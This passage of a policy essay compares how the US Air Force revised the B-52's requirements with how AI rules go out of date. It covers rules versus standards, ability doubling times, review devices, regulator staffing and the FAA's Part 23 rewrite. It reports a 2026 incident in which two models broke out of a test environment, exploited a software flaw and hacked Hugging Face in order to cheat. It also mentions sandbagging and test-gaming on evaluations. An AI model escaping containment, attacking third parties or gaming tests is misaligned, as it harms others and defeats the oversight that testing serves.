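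Klein thought the second situation was rare. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 to $15 million and predicted the engine's performance much better than a design study, although serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. He also compared 35 estimates of when eight missiles would be ready. In seven of the programmes, the estimates improved fairly continuously as work went on. The sample is small, but it supports him.

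Frederic Scherer, an economist at Harvard, objected in a comment printed with the paper that people learn different things at different speeds. In his data, doubts about whether a weapon would work at all fell sharply early in development, while doubts about its reliability, running costs and military usefulness usually lasted until late. He also guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems explained less than 30 per cent of the delays and extra costs, and that the rest had human causes, such as optimistic estimates meant to sell a programme.

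Scherer added that engineers need some firm limits, because a 12-cubic-foot navigation system will not fit into a 9-cubic-foot space, however much everyone has learned. Klein accepted that detailed decisions had to come eventually but doubted the 30 per cent figure. He asked whether Scherer meant that people could have known these things beforehand or only that they looked obvious afterwards. He noted that the fighter the armed forces had pushed hardest also needed the most changes.

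Scherer's distinction matters for AI rules. Testers can often find out before release whether a model can do a dangerous task, but how people will misuse it and how often it will fail in ordinary work may become clear only after millions of people have used it. Lawmakers who leave a rule open until testing ends will therefore learn more about a model's abilities than about its effects.

People also learn little by waiting unless someone runs tests in the meantime. Klein's developer spends the early money on experiments, whereas a legislature may learn nothing by postponing a rule. Even useful revision has drawbacks. In *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion*, Mandeles holds the Air Staff's repeated reviews partly responsible for delays and some extra spending.

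Leaving choices open is not always best. Glennan (1965), another RAND economist, concluded in *Issues in the Choice of Development Policies* that no single policy was right for every development effort. Managers have mostly fixed their choices early. In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch describe how standard project management came to require a clear definition of the mission and the system at the outset. In 1943, by contrast, the wartime atomic bomb project was pursuing four ways of making the explosive material. It eventually succeeded by combining two of them with a fifth.

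### The cost of settling a law in advance

In law, the equivalent choice is between a speed limit and a duty to drive safely. A legislature sets the speed limit before anyone drives, but a court decides what "safely" meant once an accident has happened. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. Technical standards such as EN 18286 are, despite the name, mostly rules in his sense.

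Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the right content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will decide and courts have to work out the answer in each case. A rule is therefore the cheaper choice when enough cases arise:

- Number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Suppose a detailed AI rule costs €2 million more to write than a general duty but saves €10,000 each time someone applies it. At 50 cases a year, the savings cover the extra cost after 200 cases, or four years. If advances in AI make the rule useless after two years, it will have saved only half the extra cost.

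With 500 cases a year, the same rule pays for itself in about five months, so it would be worth writing even if lawmakers had to replace it every year. Vague laws therefore suit fast-changing technology when the conduct is rare or varied, but a detailed rule about something that thousands of companies do every day can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last long.

The calculation assumes that lawmakers can find the right content for a rule if they spend enough. For a new technology, the information may not exist yet, however much they spend, as Klein argued about engines. A legislature would then have to guess what a rule should require, while a standard lets a court decide later, when more people know what happened.

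Waiting until after the harm to decide what a law requires is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to act on a law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. A court can award damages after a bad medical scan, but no company could pay for the harm an epidemic causes. So for the gravest dangers, somebody has to decide on a safeguard beforehand, even if it applies to only five developers and the cost per case is enormous. A regulator could do this for each model before its release, which avoids fixing one rule for all models but requires staff who can judge each one quickly.

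*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also separates when a law's content is set from how precise it is. A rule can set a single speed limit or different limits for dozens of types of roads and vehicles. Adding detail to an AI rule may make it fit today's products better without making it last longer.

### Steering a technology before its effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

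The Collingridge dilemma holds that people cannot foresee a technology's important effects early enough, and that control becomes much harder later. Each claim is often true, but not always. Workers who made the additive for leaded petrol died of lead poisoning in 1924, soon after it went on sale, yet American regulators did not begin to phase it down until the 1970s. They had an early warning of the danger, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. The eventual phase-out also showed that governments can remove a deeply established technology, although by then people had been exposed to lead for decades.

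Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised governments to prefer technologies and decisions that they could correct cheaply, and to keep looking for signs of error. Klein would have agreed with the first part of that advice, but the two differ on how people learn while they wait. Klein's developer learns from testing a few prototypes, whereas Collingridge's society learns from widespread use, which itself makes the technology harder to change.

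An AI company can withdraw access within hours to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. A rule about publication therefore has to be ready earlier than a rule about a service the company can switch off, even if the two models are equally capable.

### Whether law really lags behind technology

Many legal scholars describe a "pacing problem", in which technology develops faster than legislatures and regulators can respond. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, has argued that the gap is growing as technology speeds up and law-making slows down. The history of the EU's AI standards supports this view.

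Critics reply that much of the law never needed to mention the technology. Fraud is illegal whether the criminal writes the letter or has a language model write it. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a similar argument about the internet in 1996, when he warned lawyers against inventing a separate law of cyberspace because general rules of property and contract would often be enough.

Courts can also adapt a general law without waiting for legislators. In 1916 New York's highest court decided that Buick owed a duty of care to a man hurt when a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Older decisions, some dating from the time of horse-drawn coaches, had mostly limited such claims to people with a contract. The judges extended ordinary negligence law to a new industry.

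A court can adapt the law only when somebody brings a case, usually after an injury. Companies have to wait for several decisions before they know what the law requires. As precedents accumulate, a general duty acquires much of the detail of a written rule, and some of that detail can go out of date too.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, points out that people use "lag" for several problems. A technology may allow conduct that no law covers, create doubt about how an existing law applies, make a law cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having it. A new statute is an obvious remedy for the first problem, while a court or an official guideline may be enough for the second. So the critics are right that a new technology doesn't automatically need new legislation, but their best examples are general duties. A law that depends on a number, such as a compute threshold,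 is harder to adapt without new legislation, because a judge can't reinterpret 10²⁵ as 10²⁴.

### How much an ability grows during a delay

For laws that do depend on a measured ability, a simple formula shows how much a delay matters. If the ability doubles every *d* months and lawmakers fix a rule *T* months before it applies, the ability grows in the meantime by this factor:

- Growth = 2^(T/d)

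In November 1945 the Air Staff asked for a bomber that would fly at 300 miles per hour, or about 260 knots. The B-52B of December 1954 could reach 546 knots, 2.1 times the speed requested about nine years earlier. That is a doubling time of about eight and a half years.

This exaggerates the growth, because 260 knots was a required operating speed and 546 was a maximum. Officers reviewing the jet in January 1949 expected an average of 520 miles per hour. If the B-52B averaged that speed, the doubling time was about eleven and a half years. Two figures also can't show that speed was growing at a steady rate, and later B-52s were hardly faster.

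The length of task that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.6 months. The EU postponed its requirements for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. The table applies the formula to that delay and shows how long lawmakers could wait before an ability quadrupled (two doublings).

| Measure and doubling time | Growth in 16 months | Time to quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| AI task length, recent rate (3.6 months) | About 22 times | About 7 months |
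| AI task length, 2019 to 2025 (about 7 months) | About 5 times | About 14 months |
| B-52 speed, 1945 to 1954 (8.5 years) | About 1.1 times | 17 years |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over the postponement, the ability would grow about 40-fold if it doubled every 3 months and about 12-fold if it doubled every 4.5 months. Even at the older, slower rate, a rule that stopped working once the ability had quadrupled would be out of date before it applied.

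The factor of 22 matters only for a rule whose usefulness depends on how long a task AI can complete. For example, if a company must record who checked each job application its software rejected, that duty stays the same whether the underlying model can finish a two-hour programming task or a 44-hour one.

Other duties depend only partly on an AI system's ability. If a company must have a person approve an AI agent's plan before the agent starts, each approval covers more work as tasks get longer. The duty may still be useful, but the reviewer will find it harder to notice a mistake that matters 20 hours later. No formula based on task length can show how much weaker the safeguard has become, especially since most of the measured tasks involve software and many high-risk systems do something else.

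### Five ways to keep a rule current

Lawmakers who fix a rule in advance can also arrange for somebody to change it.

| Device | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 | Routine renewal, or an unplanned lapse |
| Scheduled review | Five-yearly reviews of US air quality standards | Late reviews, or reviews that change nothing |
| Trigger tied to a measurement | Anthropic's threshold for AI research | The measure stops working, or somebody redefines it |
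| Power to amend by regulation | British ministers' power to ban new drugs | New products appear faster than amendments |
| Outcome-based wording | Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 | Doubt about what the law covers |

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. Congress repeatedly renewed several temporary powers in the Patriot Act, until three lapsed in March 2020 because members could not agree on another renewal. When a safety rule lapses, people lose its protection even if everyone still thinks the rule is necessary. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by putting the expiry date on an exemption instead, such as the one for older high-risk AI systems, so that inaction would leave people better protected.

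With a scheduled review, the old rule stays in force, which is safer but makes delay easier. The US Environmental Protection Agency is supposed to review its main air quality standards every five years. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, six review periods later, when it cut the limit by 90 percent.

A trigger tied to a measurement can work faster because it doesn't depend on a calendar. But the measurement can go out of date before the rule does. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark on which models outperformed people within eighteen months of its release. A legal trigger based on it would soon have applied to every leading model.

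One proposal is to keep a protected pool of questions that experts continually replace, and to publish the procedures for choosing them. This would make it harder for developers to train on the questions. But a score of 70 per cent on harder questions is not equivalent to 70 per cent on the old ones, so the regulator would have to reset the threshold whenever the pool changed. A company that sets its own trigger can also change the definition as its models approach it, as Anthropic did.

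A power to amend by regulation lets officials update a list or number without a new statute, as the European Commission can with its compute threshold. Under a 1971 British law, ministers can add a drug to the banned list with Parliament's approval. In 2010 they did this quickly by the standards of legislation, but chemists could change a molecule faster. Ministers banned mephedrone, a stimulant that had been sold legally, in April. By July they had to ban naphyrone, which dealers were selling as a replacement.

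Parliament responded in 2016 with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which bans the supply of nearly any substance that affects the mind, with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and some other products. Chemists can no longer avoid the ban by changing a molecule, so Parliament doesn't have to keep amending the law. But the broader wording left more for the courts to interpret. In 2017 two prosecutions over nitrous oxide collapsed because of doubts about whether it counted as an exempt medicine, and the Court of Appeal had to settle the question later that year.

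### The cost of rules that keep moving

Any of these devices can impose costs on companies that have already complied. Suppose a firm spends €200,000 to meet a new AI rule and €50,000 to adapt to each revision. Four annual revisions would double its bill over five years. A leading AI company would hardly notice the extra €200,000, but a firm with sales of €1 million a year would lose 4 per cent of its sales over those five years. Frequent revisions can therefore give large companies an advantage over small ones, even when each revision is sensible.

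Companies also respond to the changes they expect. If a firm expects regulators to rewrite a rule in the spring, it has good reason not to spend money on compliance the autumn before. Some companies may have concluded from the EU's late postponement of its high-risk duties that preparing early isn't worth the money. If more of them wait next time, legislators will again find that industry isn't ready, which was a common argument for postponement.

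Announcing revisions well ahead reduces these costs but brings back the problem of delay. A year's notice is reasonable for a change to record-keeping rules, but for a test of dangerous abilities, it could mean using one chosen when models could complete tasks only a tenth as long. Regulators can avoid some of this conflict by leaving the duty to test unchanged and putting the tests in a separate document that they revise every few months. Firms would still keep paying for new tests, but they would not have to rebuild their procedures each time.

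## How buying a weapon differs from regulating AI

The Air Force rewrote the requirements for the B-52, an aircraft it would pay for, own and fly. A regulator writes rules for products that other people make, buy and use. Some of the differences make AI rules more likely than bomber requirements to go out of date, but a few make them less likely to.

### Control over the product

A military buyer can stop the work or change the contract. In December 1947 the Air Force ordered Boeing's contract canceled. It reversed the order less than seven weeks later and then amended the contract to fit a new requirement, all without consulting the public. Boeing could protest, but it had no other customer for an intercontinental bomber.

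AI developers have plenty of other customers, so they keep releasing models whether or not a regulator's requirement still makes sense. To change a binding rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones, and companies can then challenge the result in court. This makes AI rules more likely to go out of date, since the technology keeps changing while the regulator consults. The delay has some benefit because outsiders sometimes catch mistakes, as AMC did when it read RAND's studies.

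Voluntary guidance is quicker to change. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the US standards agency NIST asked for public comments in November on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone with a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) NIST can revise such a document whenever it likes, but companies are free to ignore it.

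The B-52's speed, range, weight and payload all depended on one another, so a better engine or a bigger bomb could change every number in the requirement. Lawmakers can write an AI safety rule about one thing at a time, such as keeping logs, and leave it alone when something else changes. For this reason, AI rules are less likely to go out of date than a bomber requirement, provided that lawmakers keep the duties separate and don't make them all depend on one number, such as an amount of training computation.

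### One unbuilt aircraft and many released models

When the Air Force changed the B-52's requirements in 1947, no B-52 existed, so Boeing only had to change its drawings. Lawmakers writing a new AI rule have to consider both systems that hospitals and employers already use and systems that nobody has thought of yet. They can exempt the older systems, which leaves people with less protection, or include them, which makes every revision more expensive. Both problems discourage lawmakers from revising rules, which makes the rules more likely to go out of date.

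The group of developers an AI rule needs to cover can also change quickly, whereas the Air Force didn't have to plan for others flying copies of the B-52 within six months of its first flight. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of leading models and found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A rule designed for a handful of large companies may therefore fit the most capable models for only about half a year before others can offer similar abilities.

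But a regulator can learn from more products than the Air Force could. If one company's safeguard fails, the regulator can check whether its competitors use the same one. The Air Force had few comparable projects, and the most useful of them, the B-47, was also a Boeing aircraft.

An incident in July 2026 showed how a rule can miss something its drafters did not foresee. OpenAI was testing some of its models in a closed environment when two of them broke out to cheat on the test. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

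According to a New York Times analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act. The exemption was probably reasonable in 2024, when a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory. By 2026, a model could damage another company's systems before anyone had decided to release it.

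### What mistakes cost

Outdated requirements and outdated safety rules harm different people, and some of the harm takes much longer to notice.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The bomber requirement is too easy | Taxpayers and aircrews | When officers compare the design with alternatives, or in combat |
| The bomber requirement is impossible | Taxpayers and the manufacturer | Within months or a few years, as designs fall short |
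| The safety rule passes a dangerous system | Users and bystanders | After an accident or attack, if anyone traces the cause |
| The safety rule burdens a harmless system | The developer and its customers | At once to the developer, but rarely to people who would have used a product that never appears |

The Air Force suffered much of the consequences of its own mistakes, so its officers had good reason to keep looking for them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no part in OpenAI's test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. As with compute thresholds, companies will complain about a rule that is too strict, but the people a weak rule will harm don't know it yet, so weak rules are likely to last longer.

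A strict rule can also look wasteful even when it is worth keeping. Suppose a rule covers 200 harmless models at €500,000 each per year, or €100 million in total. A looser rule would exempt them but miss one dangerous model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing €20 billion of damage. The expected damage is €200 million a year, so the strict rule is better. Yet in 99 years out of 100 nothing would have gone wrong without it, and critics could point to €100 million spent that year for no visible benefit.

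Delay usually does less harm in buying a bomber than in regulating AI. An air force that keeps an outdated requirement for another year loses some money and time, and may still have an older bomber to rely on, as the Air Force had the B-36. Three years of argument over the B-52's paper designs did little damage. A dangerous AI model could do a great deal of damage in three years without a working safeguard, so the B-52's history is a poor guide to how long a government can safely leave an AI rule open.

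### Who can check the developers' claims

AMC could check some of Boeing's claims itself. Wright Field had its own laboratories, wind tunnels and test pilots, and the Air Force had spare aircraft for experiments. *The Development of the B-52 and Jet Propulsion* includes a picture of one of them, a B-50 propeller bomber carrying the J57 jet engine for testing. AMC's engineers still made mistakes, such as supporting the turboprop for years, but in-house expertise allowed Warden to recognise that the turboprop had become a bad choice and to ask for a specific alternative.

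The government bodies that test AI have much less to work with, and their powers don't match their resources.

| Body | Staff and money in 2026 | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and advanced models | Legal power to demand it since August |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | Voluntary, often before release |
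| US testing centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | Voluntary, including before release |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and require a developer to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

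The AI Office employs more than 140 people, but most of them do other work. In July its evaluation unit had 36 staff by Stan's count, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quotes a figure of "over 40" for the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The total of 71 comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, which adds that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. That would make about 111. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

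The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed afterwards. These are sensible questions, but the Commission was still relying on the companies to describe their own failures.

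The UK's AI Security Institute is much better placed to run tests. Besides its staff and budget, it has priority access to government computing worth more than £1.5 billion. But it can't compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Models hardly change in 17 days, but a company could have released one in that time without the institute testing it first.

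The American centre, which is part of NIST, has neither legal powers nor much money. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, when the centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing. The centre therefore has access to the models of five important developers, but only while they agree.

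ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

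A low-budget test can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker with more money may get results that the testers never saw. In July the AI Security Institute warned that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computation the testers use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

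Without enough testers, a regulator has to accept more of what developers say about themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that companies still partly decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that companies would have to disclose them but would remain free to make them. The signatories of an open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, go further and want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about evaluation results and the computation they use.

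Weak technical capacity makes AI rules more likely to go out of date and makes it harder to notice when they have. A regulator who can't run a good test won't know when the required test has stopped working. This may be the easiest difference between the Air Force and an AI regulator to reduce, because a government can decide to hire another hundred engineers, whereas public procedure takes time in any democracy.

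### Optimistic forecasts and training towards a test

Manufacturers in the 1940s had good reason to promise more than they could deliver, and General Partridge suspected Boeing of doing so to keep its contract. But an optimistic range figure was a forecast about an aircraft that did not yet exist, and it had no effect on the aircraft itself. Once the bomber flew, its fuel consumption would show whether Boeing had been right.

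AI developers can fit a model to a test by training it on the test's questions. The high score is then accurate for that test but no longer shows how the model will perform elsewhere. No single test can settle that question, as a flight might for a bomber, because people will use the model for thousands of purposes that the test did not include.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to AI regulation than Boeing's forecasts are. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the cars' software could detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it, while the cars emitted far more on the road. The test had stopped measuring what the regulators cared about, even though the emissions limit had not gone out of date.

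An AI developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. It could make too little effort to bring out what the model can do, or train the model to refuse the kinds of questions that testers ask. A manufacturer had no comparable reason to understate a bomber's range. The AI test is easier to get wrong, since neither the developer nor a hurried tester gains much by finding the danger.

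Secret questions help with part of this problem. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a system for grading models on exclusive data, which developers should find harder to train for. Secrecy does less to stop models from cheating during the test, as OpenAI's did in July. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cheating by AI agents as one of the centre's research subjects. Developers and models both respond to tests, whereas publishing a test doesn't change how an aircraft performs, so AI tests are more likely to go out of date than the Air Force's were.

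### How the FAA rewrote its rule for small aeroplanes

Regulating AI is more like certifying aircraft for sale to the public than like buying a bomber. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum standards for many manufacturers, who build aircraft for other customers. Its rule for small aeroplanes, known as Part 23, was badly outdated by the 2010s.

*Understanding Part 23 Rewrite*, from the pilots' association AOPA, explains that the old rule was full of detailed requirements based on designs from the 1950s and 1960s. When a manufacturer wanted to use modern technology, the FAA often had to issue special conditions or exemptions. Safer equipment could therefore be harder to approve than equipment the drafters knew about.

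Congress passed laws in 2012 and 2013 directing the FAA to simplify its approvals, and an advisory committee made recommendations in 2013, according to Avionics Magazine's *FAA Issues New Part 23 Rule* (2016). The FAA issued the new rule in December 2016, and it took effect on 30 August 2017. AOPA's *Aircraft certification reform continues to advance* says the whole redrafting took a decade.

The new rule states the result an aeroplane must achieve and lets the manufacturer choose the method. Under the old text, for example, an ordinary single-engined aeroplane normally had to recover from a one-turn spin within one more turn. Under the new text, the aeroplane must not tend to depart from controlled flight by accident. A manufacturer can comply by preventing spins, which protects pilots who are too close to the ground to recover from one.

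The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) also stopped sorting small aeroplanes by weight and engine type and began sorting them by risk and performance, measured by how many passengers they carry and how fast they fly. Weight had been a convenient stand-in for danger, much as training computation is for AI models. The FAA could replace it because passenger numbers and speed are easy to measure. An AI regulator who wants to replace a compute threshold has no equally simple measure of what a model can do.

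The detail is now in the "means of compliance" that an applicant must use to show how the design meets each requirement. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, describes a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that achieves the rule's safety purpose. Many of these standards come from ASTM International, a private standards body. The FAA accepted the 2023 edition of ASTM's standard in May 2024 (FAA, 2024) and the 2024 edition a year later (FAA, 2025). It accepted some sections unchanged and added its own conditions to others.

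So the technical detail can now change every year while the main rule stays much the same. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, and the American example suggests this structure can work once the standards exist and somebody keeps revising them.

It also depends on capable staff. In November 2020 GAO found delays and other difficulties in the first design reviews under the new rule. AIN (2020) reported that FAA inspectors were uncertain how to apply it, and GAO wanted the agency to train them in more detail. Inspectors could check a design against a list under the old rule, but now they have to judge whether an unfamiliar method is good enough. If the FAA struggled with this after decades of certifying aircraft, an AI regulator with a few dozen testers will probably struggle more.

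Other differences favour the FAA. The physics of flight is stable, and investigators have studied accidents for a century, so engineers broadly agree on what makes an aeroplane dangerous. The FAA also approves a design before anyone can sell it, whereas authorities in the EU mostly check AI systems after they reach the market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A decade of redrafting was tolerable for small aeroplanes because they change slowly, but AI lawmakers can't start with detailed rules and expect to spend ten years replacing them.

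Aircraft certification also assumes that every copy of a design stays much the same, while AI developers update their models often. American medical device law handles updates more directly. Since late 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. A company that sells software for reading scans could then retrain it within the plan's limits without applying again. This saves time on changes the company can foresee, but an unexpected ability would still need a new review.

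### When the government buys AI

A government that buys AI for its own use has some of the Air Force's advantages. Without passing a new law, it can put safety conditions in a contract, change them when the contract is renewed and stop paying if the supplier doesn't meet them.

In April 2025, for example, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22, which told agencies what to require when buying AI. Contracts had to bar suppliers from training publicly available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Agencies also had to plan for monitoring the AI's performance. The instructions applied to renewals as well as new contracts, so they would cover older contracts once those were renewed. Companies that sell to the public have no such renewal date with their regulators.

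EU law is also stricter about older AI systems used by public bodies. High-risk systems sold before December 2027 are exempt, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a company sold similar recruitment software to a bank and a ministry in November 2027, the bank could keep using it unchanged indefinitely, while the ministry's version would have to comply within two years and nine months. The deadline limits how long an outdated system can stay in government, but it was set years ahead and may turn out to be too late.

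Governments can also use their purchases to support better tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI, which published it, has also made much of its money selling training data to AI developers. An agency could require a particular result on DualChem before buying a model, but suppliers would then have a reason to train their models for the test, and the agency would need to replace it sooner.

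These conditions protect the public only indirectly. A supplier may sell the government a safer version of a model than it sells to everyone else. Large AI companies also have so many other customers that they can refuse a contract they dislike, which would have been hard for Boeing to do with the B-52.

The government's interests as a buyer can also conflict with its duties as a regulator. AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that in May the White House was considering an order to bar companies from interfering with the government's use of AI. An agency that wants to break into a foreign network needs a model that is good at hacking and won't refuse to do it. A safety regulator would want strong safeguards on the same model, but the agency's needs might well take priority.
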